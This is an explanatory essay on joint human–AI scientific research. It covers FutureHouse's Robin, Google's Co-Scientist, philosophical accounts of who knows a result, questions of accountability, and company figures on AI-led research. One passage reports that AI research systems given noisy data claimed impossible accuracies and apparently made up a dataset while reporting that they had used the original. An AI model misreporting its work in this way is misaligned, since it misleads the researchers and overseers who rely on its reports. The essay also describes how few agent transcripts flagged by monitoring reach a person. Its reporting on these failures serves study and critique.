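# Joint human–AI knowledge production: units of selection and human correction

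## What joint human–AI research is, and the questions it raises

In joint human–AI research, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems each do part of the work of getting from a question to a published result. For example, a biologist may ask an AI system for drugs worth testing, try five of them on cells, and give the measurements back to the system for analysis. The people and AI systems together are a joint system when their linked work yields a result that neither produced alone.

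Philosophers of science can ask who knows the result of joint human–AI research when no single participant could have reached it. Evolutionary theorists can ask whether a joint human–AI system might one day compete and multiply as a unit, as organisms do. A practical worry is whether the people in such a system can still notice a mistake and stop the work, and whether groups that keep this ability will lose out to groups that don't.

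### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of the models relevant here are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise papers and write code.

A model on its own takes an input and returns an output. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as code, search or laboratory software. For example, the model requests a search, the surrounding software returns the results, and the model picks the next step. This repeats until the task is finished. The trade magazine R&D World illustrates the difference with an electronic lab notebook. A scientist using a chat interface interacts with one piece of software, while an agent can take a single instruction and then pull files from email, query the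 notebook and write a report. Engineers can also link several agents, each with its own job, into a multi-agent system.

"The AI" in a collaboration can mean several things, including the model and the agent that runs on it. Engineers can put a new model inside an old agent, and copies of one model can drive hundreds of agents at once, so anyone who wants to credit or replace the AI has to say which they mean.

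### The stages of research

Research starts with a question that somebody thinks is worth asking. Researchers turn it into a hypothesis, a definite answer that could prove wrong, then run an experiment to test it and analyse the data. Other researchers review the work, a journal or conference publishes it, and later researchers build on the finding or borrow the method. In practice, researchers usually change the hypothesis after the analysis, and sometimes the question too.

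AI systems are now used in most of these stages, including some that once seemed safe from automation. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute. Carl produced four papers with varying amounts of human help, and peer reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of them without knowing that an AI system had produced them.

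How far a system can get without people depends a good deal on how much time and money it takes to check an answer. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate with almost none of either. As Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have done well in these fields and have improved bounds on problems open for decades. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it answers only part of the question. Zitnik calls the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine.

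### Robin, step by step

One of the better documented attempts at that loop is Robin, a multi-agent system from FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. *Nature* published the work in May 2026. The earlier preprint, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes the procedure in enough detail to show who did what.

People set the question by choosing a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, and giving Robin its name. The disease is the main cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries. Robin generated general questions about it and passed them to Crow, an agent that searches the literature and writes short summaries. Robin then used 151 papers to list ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test that could show whether a drug acts on it. A language model compared the proposals two at a time and ranked them. The top-ranked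 proposal was to boost phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf and digest material, in the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that maintains the eye's light receptors.

The system also generated the hypotheses. Crow went through about 400 more papers, Robin proposed thirty existing drugs, and another agent, Falcon, wrote a long report on each drug. A tournament again determined the ranking. Robin's software draws 300 of the 435 possible pairs of drugs at random, and the judging model picks a winner from each pair. The software then fits a Bradley–Terry–Luce model to the outcomes. This model assigns each drug *i* a strength *s*ᵢ such that it beats drug *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ), and the software ranks the drugs by these strengths.

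Even this automated stage used human judgement. Specialists first compared hypotheses by hand, and the team used their verdicts to generate the judging model's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten hypotheses were also in the specialists' top ten, compared with about three expected by chance. The model was also more consistent than the specialists. When shown the same pair again, it gave the same answer 88% of the time, while they did so 61% of the time.

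ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), a think tank's summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that the AI read 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand. That is roughly an hour per paper by hand, which seems about right for careful reading and too long for skimming. The comparison covers only the reading stage. The cells in the experiment needed seven days in culture after they had covered the dish, regardless of whether a person or an AI had chosen the drugs.

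People ran the experiments. Robin had suggested fragments of light receptors as the material for the cells to swallow, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they had those available. The dean of computing at RMIT University, in an article that Stuff reprinted, notes that the scientists overrode several of Robin's suggestions about experiments. They tested the top five candidates, according to the preprint (ten, according to FutureHouse's announcement), and one of these, a compound called Y-27632, increased phagocytosis.

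A scientist uploaded the data with a prompt naming the kind of analysis wanted, and the agent Finch wrote and ran the code. Finch can give different results on the same data, partly because such analyses involve choices that human experts also make differently, such as which cells to count. Robin can therefore launch ten separate Finch runs and look for a consensus. A human analysis of the first experiment agreed with Finch's. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment to measure gene activity in the treated cells. People carried it out and did the first stage of data processing, and Finch found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.

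Robin also used the results of the first round to propose new drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, a drug already in clinical use in Japan against glaucoma. Both Finch and the human analysis found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis over untreated cells, but Finch found a 7.5-fold increase and the human analysis a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one procedural difference between the analyses, a subtraction of background signal, and report that it had little effect, so it does not obviously explain the more than fourfold gap.

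The claim that ripasudil beats Y-27632 also needs care, because the team tested ripasudil at five times the concentration and says a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation. All of these results come from cells in a dish. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, notes that any treatment would still have to go through preclinical tests and clinical trials, and The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that the team considers the finding promising but in need of further validation.

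In FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write that people executed the physical experiments "but the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". This holds up well for the choice of mechanism and drugs, but it is too strong for the rest. People picked the disease and changed the assay, and according to the preprint, Finch relied heavily on prompts that specialists had worked out. The press release for the *Nature* paper instead emphasizes that a scientist is always in the loop. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues also report that everything from the first idea of Robin to the submission of the paper took two and a half months, but they don't compare this with how long the same people would have needed on their own.

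### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Robin is a clear case of joint research. This is a claim about how the work was divided, which readers can check stage by stage, as above.

A bigger claim is that the joint system itself *knows* the result. Lin (2025) comes close to this in *Cognitio Emergens*, arguing that scientists and AI systems can form partnerships whose understanding goes beyond what either could produce independently. Lin also warns that such partnerships risk "epistemic alienation", in which researchers lose interpretive control over knowledge they formally endorse. Lin offers a conceptual framework and some illustrations, but no test that would distinguish a partnership that knows something from a person with a very good tool.

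AI companies tend to credit discoveries to the AI system rather than to its collaboration with people. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that the AI company Anthropic announced a first "discovery" in molecular biology in September 2026, made by a system of 950 agents running on its model Claude. Critics find this hard to reconcile with how science works, since new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools.

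Another claim is that selection acts on joint systems. This can be true only if joint systems are units of selection, meaning that they vary, leave descendants that resemble them, and leave more or fewer descendants because of how they vary. As a possible unit of selection, a joint system is a composite of humans and AI.

Suppose an astronomer has an agent search a million telescope images for a rare type of galaxy, and she inspects the forty candidates it returns. The research is joint, because she could never have looked through all the images herself and the agent's list would be of little use without her inspection. But she can state the evidence for every galaxy in her catalogue, so the case doesn't require a knower other than her.

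Now suppose the list has forty thousand entries, she can check only a sample, and the agent sorts the images by patterns she cannot describe. One could reasonably say that the astronomer and the agent together now know what is in the catalogue, though neither does alone. Even so, if the project ends with its grant and no later project takes over its people, software or way of working, it leaves no descendants, and selection has nothing to act on.

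Selection could also occur without any gain in knowledge. A way of combining people and agents might spread between laboratories because it produces many papers, whether or not they are correct.

Debates about authorship are mostly about responsibility. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI research agents cannot be authors because they cannot bear moral responsibility for what they contribute, and that the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose what the agents did and answer for the work. An executive at the laboratory-software firm Sapio Sciences put the rule more bluntly when he told R&D World about his company's agent, Elain: "you're signing it, not Elain". One can accept this and still think that the joint system is what knows, because the person who signs must answer for errors whether or not they could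 have found them.

### What there is to correct

Correction means finding an error and changing what is at fault, which may be a claim, a procedure or the system itself.

The familiar way to correct a claim is a retraction, in which a journal publicly withdraws a paper, but smaller corrections are also possible. If ripasudil turned out to be no better than Y-27632 at equal doses, the authors could amend that one comparison without having to change Robin.

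Correcting a procedure means changing how the work gets done, for instance by choosing a different rule for which cells Finch counts. This can also happen before the procedure produces a result. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from a *Nature* feature about Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute near Boston, wanted ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Co-Scientist first treated certain protein clusters as the drug rather than the target, and as always switching genes on, though some switch them off. Pertl and a colleague spent almost an hour correcting these errors. The system then went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one. Without the corrections, the strategies would have addressed a problem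 that did not exist, and they might well have looked just as plausible.

A plausible claim can come from a bad procedure. Undark reports that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two AI research systems by giving them deliberately noisy data. One system reported accuracies of 95% and 100%, which the noise made impossible. Both systems apparently sometimes made up a dataset, analyzed it, and wrote in the final report that they had used the original. Shah wants journals and conferences to audit the logs and code as well as the paper.

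The remaining target is the system itself. People can replace a model, rebuild an agent or switch the whole system off. The Robin team rewrote Robin, though to make it more stable and easier to use rather than to fix an error. In the version that ran the experiments, a model chose which tool to call next. It nearly always chose the same order, so the team replaced that choice with a fixed sequence of steps.

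Correcting one of these does not correct the others. Retracting a paper leaves in place the code that produced the mistake, which may also be used for the next paper. Replacing a model prevents future errors of one sort but does not correct published results. A retraction also concerns one paper, while a change to a widely used model alters the work of every laboratory that relies on it, including those where nobody had noticed a problem.

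All three kinds of correction need a person who knows the subject and the system well enough to notice that something is wrong, and who has the standing and time to act on it. Pertl's hour was useful because she and her colleague knew the biology. Infobae observes that people have mostly acquired this kind of knowledge by dealing with failed experiments and badly labelled data, which is the work that AI systems are meant to take over.

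## When people and AI systems together count as the producer of knowledge

Pertl corrected a claim from Co-Scientist using personal knowledge, but researchers often can't do this. They rely on results they have never checked and in many cases couldn't. Philosophers were arguing about who knows such results long before AI systems could do research. If a team of people can know something that none of its members knows, perhaps a team that includes an AI system can too.

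### Knowing on other people's evidence

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) considers two people, A and B. A has evidence for a claim *p*. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig holds that B's belief in *p* is rational, even if B could not carry out A's inquiry, judge its merits or understand it. But B's reasons are odd, because they aren't evidence for *p*. The case for *p* gets no stronger when B finds out that A has done the work. A chain of appeals to other people's reasons is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

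Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors on how readily high-energy light produces short-lived charmed particles. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. The team then split into five regional groups, measured 300,000 interesting events on millions of photographs, and isolated 47 charm events. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

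Hardwig reduces such cases to a pattern:

- A knows *m*, and B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that *o* follows from *m*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that *p* follows from *n* and *o* together.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

If this is the only way to reach *p*, nobody has all the evidence for it. Hardwig offers two conclusions and leaves the reader to choose. Either D and E know *p* vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding *p*, or no individual knows *p* but the community of all five does. On the second reading, D may say "we know" but not "I know". This keeps the old idea that a knower must understand the claim and have the evidence, but it makes the knower a community rather than a person. Hardwig also mentions a third option, denying that cooperative research yields knowledge at all, but finds it unattractive.

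The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied physicists at work and came to see their production of knowledge as collective. Her *How Superorganisms Change* compares experiments in high-energy physics to superorganisms. Collaborations in these experiments reach much of their agreement early, when they settle on the technology and the participating groups, whereas other fields reach it after a result. Her 1999 book *Epistemic cultures* has a section headed "The Erasure of the Individual as an Epistemic Subject". On her account, the experiment replaces the physicist as the knower, while in molecular biology individuals keep that role. Whether a field has a collective knower therefore depends on how people organise the work, not just on whether the field is modern and expensive.

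Hiller and Randall (2022) argue in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* that a group can know *p* even if none of its members does, provided the group has an epistemic structure that functions properly. This seems a necessary addition to Hardwig, because five strangers who each hold one of the five pieces of his argument but never speak to one another don't know anything together.

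### Bringing instruments into the group

In the accounts so far, only people are knowers. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) counts instruments as part of the thinking too. Vaesen, in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, retells its central case, a ship entering port. Sailors sight landmarks through an alidade, a device for taking bearings, and report the bearings to the pilot-house, where the navigator draws them on a chart with a hoey, a ruler-like tool, to plot the ship's position. No member of the crew has all the knowledge and skill this takes, and no central plan directs it. How well the crew navigates also depends on its chain of command, so one cannot work out what the group can do by adding up what its members can do. Hutchins treats people and instruments alike because both transform information and pass it on, and he insists that he means the language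 of thinking literally.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, begin with a single person. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees in the head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape fits. If a brain implant did the same job, we would call it thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button press differently just because it happens outside the skull.

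Clark and Chalmers extend this from thinking to belief with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs in a notebook. Otto looks up a museum's address and walks there, while another person, Inga, remembers the address and does the same. According to Clark and Chalmers, Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as Inga did. Four features make the case clear. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds, and each entry is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that belief requires the last feature. They expect the internet to lack several of these features for most people.

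An AI research agent is usually available, but it ought to fail the condition of automatic endorsement, because a researcher who accepts whatever it returns isn't overseeing it. A new result also fails the last condition, because nobody can have endorsed it before. The idea of the extended mind therefore fits a scientist's searchable notes much better than an agent that proposes hypotheses.

Clark and Chalmers allow that another thinker, such as a collaborator, could hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access, but the beliefs would still belong to the first person. *Socially distributed cognitive agency* (Kiverstein and Newsome, 2012) describes a later dispute in which Clark keeps extended systems centred on a biological organism, while Hutchins holds that cultural practices do much of the organising of thought. On the extended mind view, then, a scientist working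 with an AI system has at most a larger mind. Counting the two together as a new knower requires Hutchins's view, or the "we" in Hardwig's second conclusion.

### Helping to think, and being a knower

A common objection to Hutchins, and to Clark and Chalmers, is that something can contribute causally to thinking without being part of it. An observatory can't discover anything without electricity, but nobody concludes that the power station takes part in astronomy. Clark and Chalmers point out that a person with a rotation button does worse without it, but an observatory also does worse without electricity, so this doesn't settle whether the button is part of the person's thinking.

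Their better reply concerns the role that a part plays. The button does something that would count as thinking if it happened in the head, while a power station plays a role more like that of the heart, which the brain also needs. They add that explaining Otto's walk by his belief about what the notebook contains, rather than by his belief about the museum, takes "one step too many". That works for Otto because he uses the notebook so constantly that mentioning it explains nothing further. It works less well for AI research, where explaining why an analysis by the agent Finch reported a 7.5-fold effect may require saying which cells Finch counted and why. That extra step contains the interesting information. This suggests treating Finch as doing some of the thinking, though not as part of any one scientist's mind.

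The philosopher of science Ronald Giere accepts that thinking can be distributed across people and machines, but not that knowing can. His example, as Vaesen reports it, is a person using a desktop computer to multiply ten-digit numbers. Together they work faster than the person could alone, so they form a cognitive system. But it would be strange to say that the pair remembers the answer, let alone regrets forgetting it. Giere likewise holds that the Hubble Space Telescope produces images as a whole system, with its detectors, relay satellites and staff, but that only the people in the system know anything about galaxies.

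Vaesen argues that one cannot stop there. Suppose the Hubble system has the overall function Φ of producing knowledge, and break Φ into steps:

φ₁ (capture data) → φ₂ (send them to Earth) → φ₃ (make them readable) → φ₄ (turn them into knowledge)

If only a person can perform φ₄, then φ₄ is already the production of knowledge and no longer differs from Φ. The instrument, which delivers data, and the scientist, who knows, are then two separate systems. This is the traditional picture of individual minds that Giere wanted to replace. Giere replied that Vaesen had misread the principle that puts people and artifacts on a par.

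The step from φ₄ to Φ looks too quick in any case. The scientist turns images into knowledge, while the whole system does the larger task of turning starlight into knowledge. Similarly, the last worker on an assembly line finishes the car but does only part of the factory's work. Vaesen can still make a weaker claim, that the two-system description is no worse than the alternative and that we should keep the older description when both are equally good. This seems fair for Hubble, as long as the scientists understand what the whole instrument can do.

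The case for requiring a person's approval is much less convincing when she can't assess what she approves. Vaesen imagines an instrument that does every calculation and writes a brilliant report on the age of the universe. On Giere's assumptions, the report becomes knowledge only when a scientist approves it. If she has no way to check it, it is hard to see what her approval adds.

### A test for tool, partner and component

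Whether an AI system thinks or believes is very hard to settle. Where the evidence for a result lies is easier to find out, and Hardwig's cases turn on that. So the test concerns a particular step in the research, and it has three questions:

1. Did the AI system settle something that a competent researcher could have settled differently and that the result depends on? If not, it is a *tool* at that step.
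2. If it did, can at least one of the people state the grounds for the choice and judge whether they are good? If so, the AI system is a *partner*.
3. If nobody can, does the joint system contain checks that would probably have exposed a wrong choice? If so, the AI system is a *component*, and the joint system is the best candidate for the knower. If not, nobody knows the result, even if it happens to be true.

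The first question follows Patton (2019), who calls something an epistemic tool for an agent if some procedure lets it supply knowledge that is acceptable under the agent's method. A thermometer is such a tool even for someone who can't explain how it works. The second question comes from Hardwig's distinction between having evidence and having reasons to trust someone who has it. The third takes Hiller and Randall's condition that a group's structure must work properly and applies it to a group that includes machines.

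"Partner" does not imply anything about intentions or feelings here. Lin uses the word differently, in a classification of collaborations by who holds authority. In Lin's "directed" arrangement, people set the problem and the methods, and validate what the AI produces before it informs a claim. But a researcher may keep the authority to approve every result while no longer understanding why any of them is true.

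A calculator is a tool, because the user chooses the calculation and the rules of arithmetic determine the result. On Gertler's reading of Clark and Chalmers, a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses may also be part of her cognitive processing. These claims are compatible, because she is still the only knower even if the calculator is part of her extended mind.

**A chatbot used for editing** is also a tool, as long as the author limits it to editing. *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* discloses one such use. The author asked a language model for changes such as better clarity and less redundancy, prohibited new claims, examples and citations, and reviewed every rephrasing by hand. The review is important because small edits can change a claim. If a chatbot changes "is associated with" to "causes", it has decided something that the result depends on. The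 chatbot becomes a partner for that sentence if the author notices the change and agrees with it, but if the author misses it, the paper makes a claim that nobody has grounds for.

**An agent that chooses the analysis** can have any of the remaining roles. If a scientist reads the code, sees which cells the agent excluded and can defend the exclusion, the agent is a partner. In the Robin experiments, the human analysis gave people their own evidence that ripasudil increased phagocytosis. But the difference between the human estimate and Finch's remains unexplained, so on the third question, neither the people nor the joint system knew how large the effect was. A consensus among repeated Finch runs would reduce the effect of random variation, but the runs may well share a mistake.

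**A proof that no author can follow unaided** is the best case for counting an AI system as a component of the producer. Suppose an AI agent writes a proof of 200,000 lines. The authors run it through a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every line follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. The proof passes. The authors understand the theorem but not the argument. The agent chose how to prove it, and nobody can judge the reasoning, but the checker would almost certainly have caught a false step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement in the file is the theorem they have in mind, which the checker can't do.

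Small changes to the story give the agent a different role. Without the checker or some equivalent, nobody knows the theorem. If the agent can explain the proof well enough for one author to follow it, the agent is a partner. If ten authors each master a tenth of the proof, the case is like Hardwig's physics paper, and the "we" that knows the theorem can consist of people alone.

Whether the proof shows that a joint system can know something no person knows depends on which of Hardwig's conclusions one accepts. Someone who believes in vicarious knowledge can say that the authors know the theorem because they know that the checker is reliable. But Hardwig's chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and here it ends with a file and a program. One could reply that the checker's verdict is itself evidence, like a thermometer reading, so the authors know *that* the theorem is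 true even though they lack the mathematical reasons *why*. If that is enough to know a theorem, there is no need to count the joint system as a knower. If knowing a theorem requires possessing the proof, only the joint system could qualify. The second standard is closer to what mathematicians usually want from a proof, but choosing it is as much a preference about how to use the word "know" as a discovery about the case.

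### Who answers for the result

The test doesn't settle who should answer for an error. Pennock, Resnik and Hosseini distinguish causing something from being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is more likely to be morally responsible. On their account, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, are a moral agent and had a relevant duty. A moral agent must understand its duties and have its own motivation to fulfil them. They see insufficient evidence that present AI agents have what this requires, such as consciousness, self-awareness or a capacity for guilt. They acknowledge that some philosophers require less, and they don't rule out that future systems will qualify as moral agents.

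The awkward case for them is a paper that has no eligible author because the AI agent did almost everything and the human only read the draft. They reply that people should contribute more from the start, or at least audit the data or reproduce some of the work afterwards. This is sensible advice for running a laboratory, but it leaves open who produced the knowledge when people ignore it.

They also make two comparisons that are in tension. They liken an AI agent to a faulty fuel pump, which we repair or replace but don't blame. But they also say scientists should treat it *as if* it were a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They note that we don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct, presumably because the student can answer for it. An AI agent can't, so they argue that the scientist has to answer for everything. Otherwise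 nobody would, which they call morally indefensible.

This is a good reason to assign somebody the duty of answering questions, sharing the code and correcting the record, but a weaker reason to blame that person. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* treats causal control over the outcome, such as the ability to prevent an accident, as a necessary condition of responsibility. A scientist who couldn't have detected her agent's error had no control over it, though she did control whether to use the agent and whether to publish. US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness, and Pennock and his co-authors have argued that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would be reckless. They concede that such a charge would be unprecedented, and that institutions would need guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

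Granata (2025), in *Notes on a sociology of generative knowledge*, would widen the inquiry when an AI-assisted analysis misleads by asking which link in the process failed. The dataset may have been unrepresentative, the prompt may have favoured one explanation, or the reviewers may have waived replication because the result was new. This approach avoids blaming the machine or holding the last person to sign solely responsible. It works only where outsiders can inspect the links, and Granata explicitly excludes proprietary platforms that forbid audits.

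A joint system seems able to know something for which only its human members are accountable, because knowledge and accountability have different conditions. Knowing requires a true claim and a structure that properly supports it, while being accountable requires a moral agent with a duty. The 99 physicists were already accountable for numbers that many of them couldn't have derived. Even if knowing something in science includes being ready to defend it, a group can meet this requirement through some of its members, as a committee does through its chair.

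Working with an AI system can change what people answer for. An astronomer who has inspected forty galaxies can answer for each entry in her catalogue. The mathematicians who used an agent to produce the unreadable proof can answer only for their reliance on the agent and the checker, including whether they chose a sound checker and stated the theorem correctly. That is a real responsibility, but they can meet it only if they can find out how reliable the system is.

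*Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* proposes that once software carries out the routine work, scientific authorship should rest on posing original questions, developing concepts and taking responsibility. Robin already generates research questions about a disease that people have chosen. If such systems improve, posing questions and developing concepts will no longer distinguish people from AI agents, and responsibility will be the only remaining criterion that does.

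### One knower, one thinker, one unit of selection

A joint system that knows something need not be a single thinker. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) approaches this from evolutionary theory, responding to a proposal that humans and AI might become a new evolutionary individual. Shi doesn't dispute the proposal but argues that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one. Evolutionary individuality depends on whether parts form a higher-level unit on which selection can act, while cognitive individuality, in Shi's sense, depends on whether they jointly maintain and revise representations of the world. According to Shi, many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals but not cognitive ones, and people and AI systems could also become more integrated in their thinking without forming a new unit of selection.

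Shi distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI:

| Level | What marks it | Status, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | Removing the AI's output leaves the user's thinking routines as they were | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI organises or retrieves information; people keep the goals and the evaluation | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Each side's next step regularly depends on the other's, in a routine that lasts | Emerging |
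| Partial informational integration | Shared records make the system's future depend on its joint history | Possible in agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | People and AI jointly maintain representations, use them across domains and revise them in line with human goals | Not established |

Heavy use alone doesn't move a system up this scale. A navigation system can become indispensable to a driver and still be an external support, so the objection about causal contributions applies here too. For the highest level, Shi would want evidence that, among other things, human recollection changes the AI's record, the AI's retrieval measurably changes what people later recall or infer, and the shared content carries over to different kinds of task.

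This standard draws on human language and on episodic memory, the memory of particular events, and Shi calls the focus on representations a theoretical choice. The standard is demanding for research groups. The 99 physicists probably wouldn't meet it, although they measured something that none of them could have measured alone. The people who wrote the long proof probably wouldn't meet it either, since the agent's work can count as a component even if they share no memory with the agent. A joint system could therefore know a theorem and still rank quite low on Shi's scale.

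A laboratory whose agents carry a common record from one project to the next may reach the fourth level, even if no one would call the laboratory a mind. Shi notes that an error in such a record can influence later retrieval and decisions.

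## How much research is done jointly, and how good it is

Counting how often AI systems act as tools, partners or components would require a record of who did what at each step. AI companies have begun to publish such counts for their own research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. The evidence for biology and mathematics is mainly case studies, which are a poor guide to how common joint work is but a better guide to its quality.

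### Counts from inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3. Most of the work was therefore still done under close human direction.

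IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The sample is large, but Anthropic chose it and used Claude to grade Claude's work. A constant bias in the grading couldn't easily produce a rise from 1% to 26%. The AL4 threshold could exaggerate the rise, though, if many tasks were just below it in February and needed only a small improvement to cross it. Outsiders may eventually be able to check the results, since Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company plans to give third-party evaluators access comparable to that of its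 own employees.

An automation level also doesn't show whether anyone understands the work. A researcher who supervises a task at AL4 might be able to defend every choice the agent made, or might only have glanced at the result. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any given time in August. Its monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The monitoring is a safety check, and researchers also see their own agents' output, but these figures give some idea of how little of the activity people can read.

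According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this is total running time and doesn't mean OpenAI gained the equivalent of three more researchers per person. Use is very uneven. The median researcher uses over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while one at the 90th percentile uses over $7,000.

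OpenAI's figure for human help is more useful. An AI classifier judged the outcomes of researchers' sessions with agents. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore usually needed steering on tasks much shorter than the few days in the definition of the intern. An intern works under direction, so this fits the definition, but it is far from research without people. The figure leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and it counts a brief hint the same as a complete change of plan.

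All of these numbers come from companies that sell the systems they measure, and retelling can inflate them further. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI itself reported that attendance fell at several teams and that one team stopped its sessions.

### Does the research go faster?

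OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began tracking in January 2025. It adds that its computing power also grew a lot in that time, and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such metrics. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI has significantly sped up its research. But the company doesn't yet believe AI has doubled its pace, even though Claude writes a large majority of the code added to its products.

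These statements fit together because of Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project and agents make it ten times faster. The project as a whole then goes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.6 times faster, and even instant coding would only raise this to about 1.7. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because people now have more code to review than they can keep up with.

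Surveys of researchers aren't a reliable way to measure the speed-up either. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet estimated afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The developers used early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems. Their misjudgement is more worrying, because better tools wouldn't obviously correct it. On the other hand, METR's review also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI research accelerates substantially before it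 is fully automated.

### A list of drugs from Co-Scientist

The useful test of joint research in biology is whether the results hold up in the laboratory. Google's Co-Scientist, the system Pertl had to correct about MYC, is a group of agents built on the language model Gemini 2.0. A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and another criticises them as a peer reviewer would. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates. Another agent rewrites or combines the best ones, which are then ranked again. The system also collects recurring criticisms and feeds them into the next round.

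The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If hypotheses *i* and *j* have ratings *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ, the expected probability that *i* wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

The winner of each match gains points and the loser drops points, with larger changes when the result was unexpected. Robin uses the same mathematical model for its drugs, with strength *s*ᵢ = 10^(*R*ᵢ/400), but it fits all the matches together, while Elo updates the ratings after each match. In both systems, a high rating means that a language model preferred the hypothesis, which may still be false.

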